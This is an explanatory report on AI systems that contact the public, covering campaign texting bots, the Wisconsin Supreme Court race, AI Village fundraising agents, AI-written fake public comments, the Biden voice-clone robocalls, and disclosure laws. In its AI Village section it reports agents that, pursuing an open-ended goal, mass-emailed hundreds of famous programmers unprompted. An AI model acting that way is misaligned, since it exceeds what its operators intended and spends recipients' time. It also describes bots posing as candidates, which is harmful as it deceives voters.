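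## AI agents soliciting the public in campaigns and on their own

Campaigns have adopted AI texting faster than researchers have tested it. By October 2026, a growing number of American candidates were using language models to text with voters, and a small project had let AI agents ask strangers for donations with little human direction. This outreach had no control group, so records of it can't show what people would have done otherwise. They do give some idea of how many people engage with an AI without being paid, which the online experiments couldn't measure.

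### Campaign texting in 2026

In an early example from December 2023, the campaign of Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for Congress in Pennsylvania, had an AI called Ashley phone likely primary voters. Ashley had made thousands of calls by the time The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported on it. It told people that it was an AI tool and was recording the call. It could answer questions about Daniels' platform in several languages, and it offered contact with a real person when it had no answer. The campaign wanted the calls to bring in volunteers, donations and feedback on its message.

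More than two years later, AI phone calls were still not routine. A Republican operative quoted in Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) described AI agents that phone voters as on the horizon.

Texting spread sooner. CBS News describes texting systems that combine a language model with campaign-approved material and instructions on how to engage voters. They can hold thousands of conversations a day and record what voters care about, and some also try to change voters' minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat challenging a Republican congressman in West Virginia, told CBS that he was "personally pretty against AI". His campaign used the chatbots anyway, as another way to make people feel listened to.

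Accounts differ on who sends the first message. In NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, from July 2026, the Republican strategist Eric Wilson says that a human almost always writes and sends it, and that the AI responds once the recipient replies. But in Campaigns and Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, Andrew Missey, co-founder of the texting company Convos, says that his company's AI agent sends the "starter texts" itself. A blogger at tombedor.dev suspected a third arrangement, in which an AI writes the texts and a person only presses send, after getting political texts from an "Emma" who sometimes answered quickly and sometimes took several hours.

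Companies also differ in how they present their bots. Convos encourages campaigns to disclose the AI in the opening text. Other companies train bots to sound like the candidate. Subtext, which sells one such system with Akillion, advertises immediate replies "in the candidate's voice", with staff taking over sensitive conversations. Josh Justice, who runs a conventional texting company, told NPR that a disclaimer makes AI texting much better but that he still considers it unethical. Both he and the AI companies have a commercial interest in their views.

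The campaigns that have talked publicly about AI texting are probably not typical. Axios and NPR describe Republicans as quicker to adopt AI, but Daniels and Parsi are Democrats. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, another AI texting company, told NPR that clients avoid publicity partly to protect their methods and partly because they don't know how the public will react.

### The Wisconsin Supreme Court race

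The best-documented case is Wisconsin's April 2026 state supreme court election. Defend Our Courts, which supported the liberal candidate Chris Taylor, worked with Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided. One message, quoted in Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), offered to answer questions about Taylor's record at any time before the recipient voted on Tuesday. The sender disclosed that it was "a virtual assistant", although some people may not have taken the phrase to mean an AI.

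Tom Carroll, who runs Convos, told Wisconsin Public Radio that the assistant was unlike ChatGPT because it drew only on information from Defend Our Courts. This limits the assistant's sources but doesn't guarantee accurate answers. Nathan Rifkin, whose company provides organising and fundraising technology to progressives, told NPR that he thinks the risks outweigh the benefits, partly because chatbots can give false information. People can also lead them into making horrific statements, which is especially damaging when the chatbot speaks as the candidate.

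Published counts of the Wisconsin conversations differ by a factor of about two. The table lists them alongside Vector Political's figures for the first half of 2026.

| Source of the count | Texts or people texted | Replies or conversations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin Public Radio | more than 1.1 million people | more than 10,000 people replied | about 0.9% |
| KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* | more than 1 million people | more than 10,000 conversations | about 1% |
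| Other reports on Wisconsin | about 1.17 million texts | 21,316 conversations | about 1.8% |
| Vector Political, quoted by NPR | 2.5 million texts | 20,000 to 30,000 conversations | 0.8–1.2% |

The Wisconsin figures of 21,316 and "more than 10,000" may be consistent, or they may count different things, since one person can have several conversations.

The number of conversations Vector has had depends heavily on how "conversation" is defined. Santalucia says that 5–10% of people reply, and that 10–20% of those go on to exchange ten or more texts. If each of the 2.5 million texts went to a different person, 125,000 to 250,000 people would have replied, far more than the 20,000 to 30,000 conversations he reports. The figures are consistent if he counts only long exchanges as conversations, or if the company texted the same people repeatedly.

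Subtext says its response rate of 4.77%, a peak rather than an average, is nearly five times the industry standard. In Campaigns and Elections' *Political SMS Solved Scale. But Not Replies*, Carroll writes that some voters reply to ask for a polling place or dispute a policy, but others are trying to opt out without using the standard keywords.

Even the highest Wisconsin count leaves little room for the conversations to have affected the election. Suppose that each conversation made the recipient 5 percentage points more likely to vote. That is a generous assumption, since the planning script in the 2008 Pennsylvania trial raised turnout by 4.1 points among the people callers reached. Leaving aside any effect of the opening text, the average effect on everyone texted would be:

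21,316 / 1,170,000 × 5 points = 0.018 × 5 points = 0.09 points

With 10,000 conversations among 1.1 million people, it would be about 0.05 points.

At 5 points each, 21,316 conversations would produce about 1,070 extra votes. The campaign reportedly cost $84,000, or $79 per extra vote, compared with the $128 that VoteAmerica calculated for ordinary texts to strangers in 2016. But this estimate depends entirely on the assumed effect. If each conversation added 1 point instead of 5, an extra vote would cost about $394.

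The opening text may well have mattered more than the conversations. If the Wisconsin texts raised turnout as much as the average text to a stranger (0.22 to 0.58 percentage points, depending on the election), they would have produced between 2,600 and 6,800 extra votes even if nobody had replied. This estimate is also rough, because those averages come mostly from reminders, while the Wisconsin texts invited people to discuss a candidate. And since the recipients were undecided, some of the extra votes would have gone to Taylor's opponent.

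None of these figures measures what the campaign achieved. Taylor won easily and would probably have won without the texts. If Defend Our Courts had texted only a random half of its list, with about 585,000 people in each group, it could have reliably detected an effect on turnout as small as 0.25 points. That is small enough to detect the effect of a typical text in a low-interest election, but not the 0.09 points that the conversations might have added. Measuring whether the texts won votes for Taylor would be harder, since ballots are secret.

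Texts may also reach fewer people in future. Carroll cites industry estimates that people open more than 90% of texts, but Campaigns and Elections reports that Apple and other companies now filter some solicitations out of the main inbox. Many voters have begun to ignore campaign texts because they get so many. Jessica Alter, who chairs a nonprofit that provides digital marketing to Democrats, told NPR that AI isn't best used to "rescue channels that people already hate".

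### Agents with a goal of their own

The campaign systems work from lists and instructions that people give them. The AI agents in AI Village, a public experiment by the organisation AI Digest, get a broad goal and decide for themselves whom to contact and how. AI Digest's *Season 1 Recap* credits the idea to Daniel Kokotajlo, who proposed giving 100 agents their own computers and streaming everything they did. AI Digest started with four agents and asked them to raise money for a charity of their choice, running them for about two hours a day over 30 days in 2025.

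The agents chose Helen Keller International and set up a page on the donation site JustGiving. They later added the Malaria Consortium. On the last day, their appeal *Last Chance to Make a Difference!* reported $1,481 from 17 supporters for Helen Keller International and $503 from 9 for the Malaria Consortium. The total of $1,984 was 28% of their $7,000 goal.

In 2026, the AI Village agents raised money for Doctors Without Borders to mark the project's first anniversary. Partway through the campaign, one agent, gemini-3-1-pro, reported 12 donors in *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village*. Claude Opus 46 Model's fundraising page, *AI Village Turns 1*, later showed $505 raised towards a goal of $5,000.

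Newer and more capable agents raised about a quarter as much as the first group. Pulse Augur's *AI agents raise less money for charity despite increased capabilities* summarises Shoshannah Tekofsky's essay on the decline and describes a shift in the agents' attention from people to other AIs. The rules had also changed, and by 2026 the agents were under a strict ban on unsolicited outreach to humans, which rules out most of what a fundraiser does. The first campaign may also have attracted donors because AI fundraising was new. With so few donors, a couple of generous people could account for much of the difference.

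Neither total is a good measure of how well AI agents can raise money. AI Digest streams the agents' work to the public, and some donors may have given because they liked the experiment. Nobody knows how many people saw the appeals, or whether the donors would have given to the same charities anyway. A fairer test would be to split a charity's mailing list in half, send one half an appeal from a named fundraiser and the other half the same appeal from an AI, and compare donations across everyone in each half.

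The agents have also tried to gather people in person. In June 2025, they invited the public to a park in San Francisco to celebrate a story they had written. About 23 people came, against a goal of 100. That is an achievement, because attending an event takes more effort than signing a petition, but again nobody knows how many people saw the invitation. Later the agents organised a cleanup of Devoe Park in New York. The project's *#rest Collaboration Showcase* lists a toolkit of templates and checklists based on that experience for other groups to copy.

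The ban on unsolicited outreach followed an episode in December 2025, when AI Digest gave the agents the goal of doing "random acts of kindness". According to AI Village's own summary, quoted in *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious* (It's FOSS), the agents took this to mean sending hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers. Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum complained. Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go, got an email on Christmas Day thanking him for decades of work. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025) reproduces his expletive-filled public reply, which included the line "I can't remember the last time I was this angry."

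The email asked Pike for nothing, and the sender's name identified it as an AI model. His anger is therefore some evidence against assuming that thanks from a machine will work. But the recipients were famous programmers, some of whom have strong views about AI, and only the annoyed ones had much reason to speak up. There is no count of recipients who were pleased or indifferent.

Pike was angry at the people behind the system, not at the agent. Gizmodo reports that Adam Binksmith, one of AI Village's creators, acknowledged Pike's "strong negative experience" but defended the value of observing how agents pursue open-ended goals. According to Cloud Summit's *When a Legend Says the F-Word to AI*, AI Village said the agents had only recently started mass-emailing. AI Village told them to stop sending unsolicited emails and admitted that it should probably have done so sooner.

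A human fundraiser needs hours to email hundreds of strangers, which limits how many people get bothered. Agents save the sender most of that time, but each recipient still has to read and delete the message. An operator who counts only donations will miss the time recipients spend.

### Impersonation and manufactured support

Some senders use AI to keep people from voting. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, voters got recorded calls in which an AI clone of President Biden's voice told Democrats to save their vote for November. This was false, because voting in a primary doesn't stop anyone from voting in November. The state's attorney general estimated that 5,000 to 25,000 calls were made. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted to commissioning them and said he had wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI. The Federal Communications Commission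 fined him $6 million. In 2025, a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate.

Nobody has measured whether the calls lowered turnout. If the recording discouraged voting as much as other recordings have encouraged it in low-interest elections (0.58 percentage points on average), 25,000 calls would have prevented about 145 votes. The number could be higher because voters might treat an instruction from the president differently from an ordinary reminder. However, a genuine and credible voice had only weak effects in the Texas trial of recorded endorsements. The stronger reason to worry is that the method is cheap and easy to repeat, and a close local election can be decided by a few dozen votes.

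AI can also make it look as if people have acted when they haven't. Organisers usually have to persuade people to write to an official or comment on a proposed rule. A language model can write the letters and comments without those people, and can word each one differently so that officials don't recognise a form letter.

In 2019, Max Weiss, then a Harvard student, submitted 1,001 comments written by an early language model, as a test, to a federal website that was collecting comments on a change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. He then told the agency and asked it to discard them. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* reports that his comments made up more than half of all those received, and that people who tried to tell them from human ones did no better than chance.

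In a field experiment published in 2023 as *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation*, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to some 7,100 American state legislators. People had written some of the emails, and GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, had written the rest. The response rate for the AI-written emails was less than 2 percentage points lower. The experiment measured replies, not votes, but it shows that an undisclosed AI can get an official's attention almost as well as a constituent can.

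The Los Angeles Times reported in 2026 that an advocacy platform that uses AI had been used to send the Los Angeles area's air quality regulator more than 20,000 comments against proposed limits on gas appliances. When the regulator's staff contacted a small sample of the people named as senders, at least three said they had not written. Three denials are too few to show how many of the comments were false. The board rejected the proposal in a close vote, but it may have done so without the comments.

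Fake comments could also weaken honest mobilisation. An official who suspects that a machine wrote most of the letters has less reason to read any of them, including those from people an organiser persuaded to write. A false count of supporters can also mislead the public, because people are more inclined to act when they think others are.

### Disclosure rules in December 2026

No US federal rule requires campaigns to tell people they are talking to an AI, but several narrower rules affect AI outreach.

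| Rule | What it covers | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| FCC ruling (2024) | Phone calls with AI-generated voices | Consent before calling a mobile phone |
| California's bot law (in force since 2019) | Online bots used to sell something or influence a vote | No deception about being a bot |
| North Dakota's rule | Campaigns that use virtual assistants to message voters | Disclosure in the first message |
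| Article 50 of the EU's AI Act (in force since August 2026) | AI systems meant to interact directly with people | Disclosure by the first interaction, unless it is obvious |

**Phone calls.** In February 2024, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices fall under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a 1991 law that restricts calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice". Wisconsin Public Radio says that the New Hampshire calls prompted the FCC to make AI-generated voice calls illegal, but the ruling doesn't ban all such calls. A campaign needs a person's consent before an AI caller rings their mobile phone, but it can make a few noncommercial calls to a home landline without consent. The ruling doesn't require the caller to say that its voice is artificial, and Ashley's disclosure wouldn't have made calls to mobile phones lawful without consent. In 2025, the Supreme Court decided that federal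 trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's interpretations of the law, so a court could still interpret it differently.

Recipients can sue for at least $500 per unlawful call. If Defend Our Courts had phoned 1.1 million people without consent, it could have been liable for more than $550 million. This risk is probably one reason campaigns have mostly used AI to text rather than call.

The same federal law restricts texts from automatic dialling systems, but a 2021 Supreme Court decision narrowed that category to little more than equipment that generates phone numbers randomly or in sequence. Software that texts people on a voter list usually falls outside it. Many campaigns still have a person press send, which makes it harder to argue that the system is automatic.

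California's bot law, passed in 2018, forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them and influence their vote. It protects senders who disclose the bot. The law applies to bots "online", defined in terms of public websites and apps, so it may not cover ordinary text messages. NPR nevertheless lists California and North Dakota as states where campaigns must disclose a virtual assistant in the first message, and adds that New Jersey may soon require campaigns to disclose AI that gives out election information.

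Most state laws on AI in campaigns deal with deepfakes. KSL counts 29 states that ban political deepfakes or require labels on them. As FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* explains, most of these laws cover only ads that show candidates doing or saying things they never did or said, and many apply only in the 60 or 90 days before an election. A law limited to such ads doesn't cover a chatbot that argues for a candidate in a text conversation.

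Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide an AI system to design it so that people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person in the circumstances. The exception could apply to typed conversations, since nearly everyone in the British label experiment recognised the chatbot without a label. But those participants had signed up for an online study, and it is harder to recognise an AI from a single text sent by an unknown number.

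Article 50 also requires anyone who publishes AI-generated text on matters of public interest to disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. None of these duties requires the AI to reveal who instructed it or what the instructions are. A separate EU regulation requires political advertisements to identify their sponsor.

### The incentive to conceal and the limits of labels

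A sender gains from hiding an AI only if disclosure makes people less likely to act. For a campaign like the one in Wisconsin, the gain in votes would be:

votes gained by concealment = people texted × conversation rate × effect per conversation × share of the effect lost to disclosure

With the higher Wisconsin count and the assumed 5-point effect, the first three terms multiply to about 1,070 votes. If disclosure cut the effect by 80%, as it did for sales calls in 2019, concealment would gain about 850 votes. If disclosure cut it by 11%, as found among truck drivers, concealment would gain about 120. If disclosure made no difference, as in most of the label experiments on opinions, concealment would gain no votes.

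To deter concealment, the expected fine has to exceed that gain. If the campaign values a vote at $79, 850 votes are worth about $67,000. With a 1-in-20 chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed $1.3 million. For 120 votes, about $190,000 would be enough. These figures leave out damage to the campaign's reputation, which may be the stronger deterrent, since anyone who gets a text can send a screenshot to a reporter.

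Missey offered some evidence that companies can also have an incentive to disclose AI use. He said that some people reply more readily, and have longer conversations, when they know from the start that they are texting with an AI. He called this anecdotal, and his company benefits if people believe it. A texting company could test the claim at almost no cost by randomising whether its opening texts disclose the AI and counting the replies, but no such result appears to have been published.

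If labels don't reduce an AI's influence, senders have no reason to avoid them, but labels also do little to protect people from manipulation. They still let people decline to talk to a machine, but they don't show who is behind the message. Stefanie Party, an Ohio voter who gets up to five political texts a day, told NPR that even if she were talking to an AI that claimed to be giving her good information, she would have "no idea who's on the other side of that".

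When a message asks people to vote or donate, naming the organisation behind it is probably more useful than saying it comes from an AI, because people then know whom to hold responsible and complain to. Neither disclosure does much against someone who means to deceive, as the New Hampshire calls show. The recording used the president's voice, and the calls displayed the phone number of a local Democrat who had nothing to do with them.
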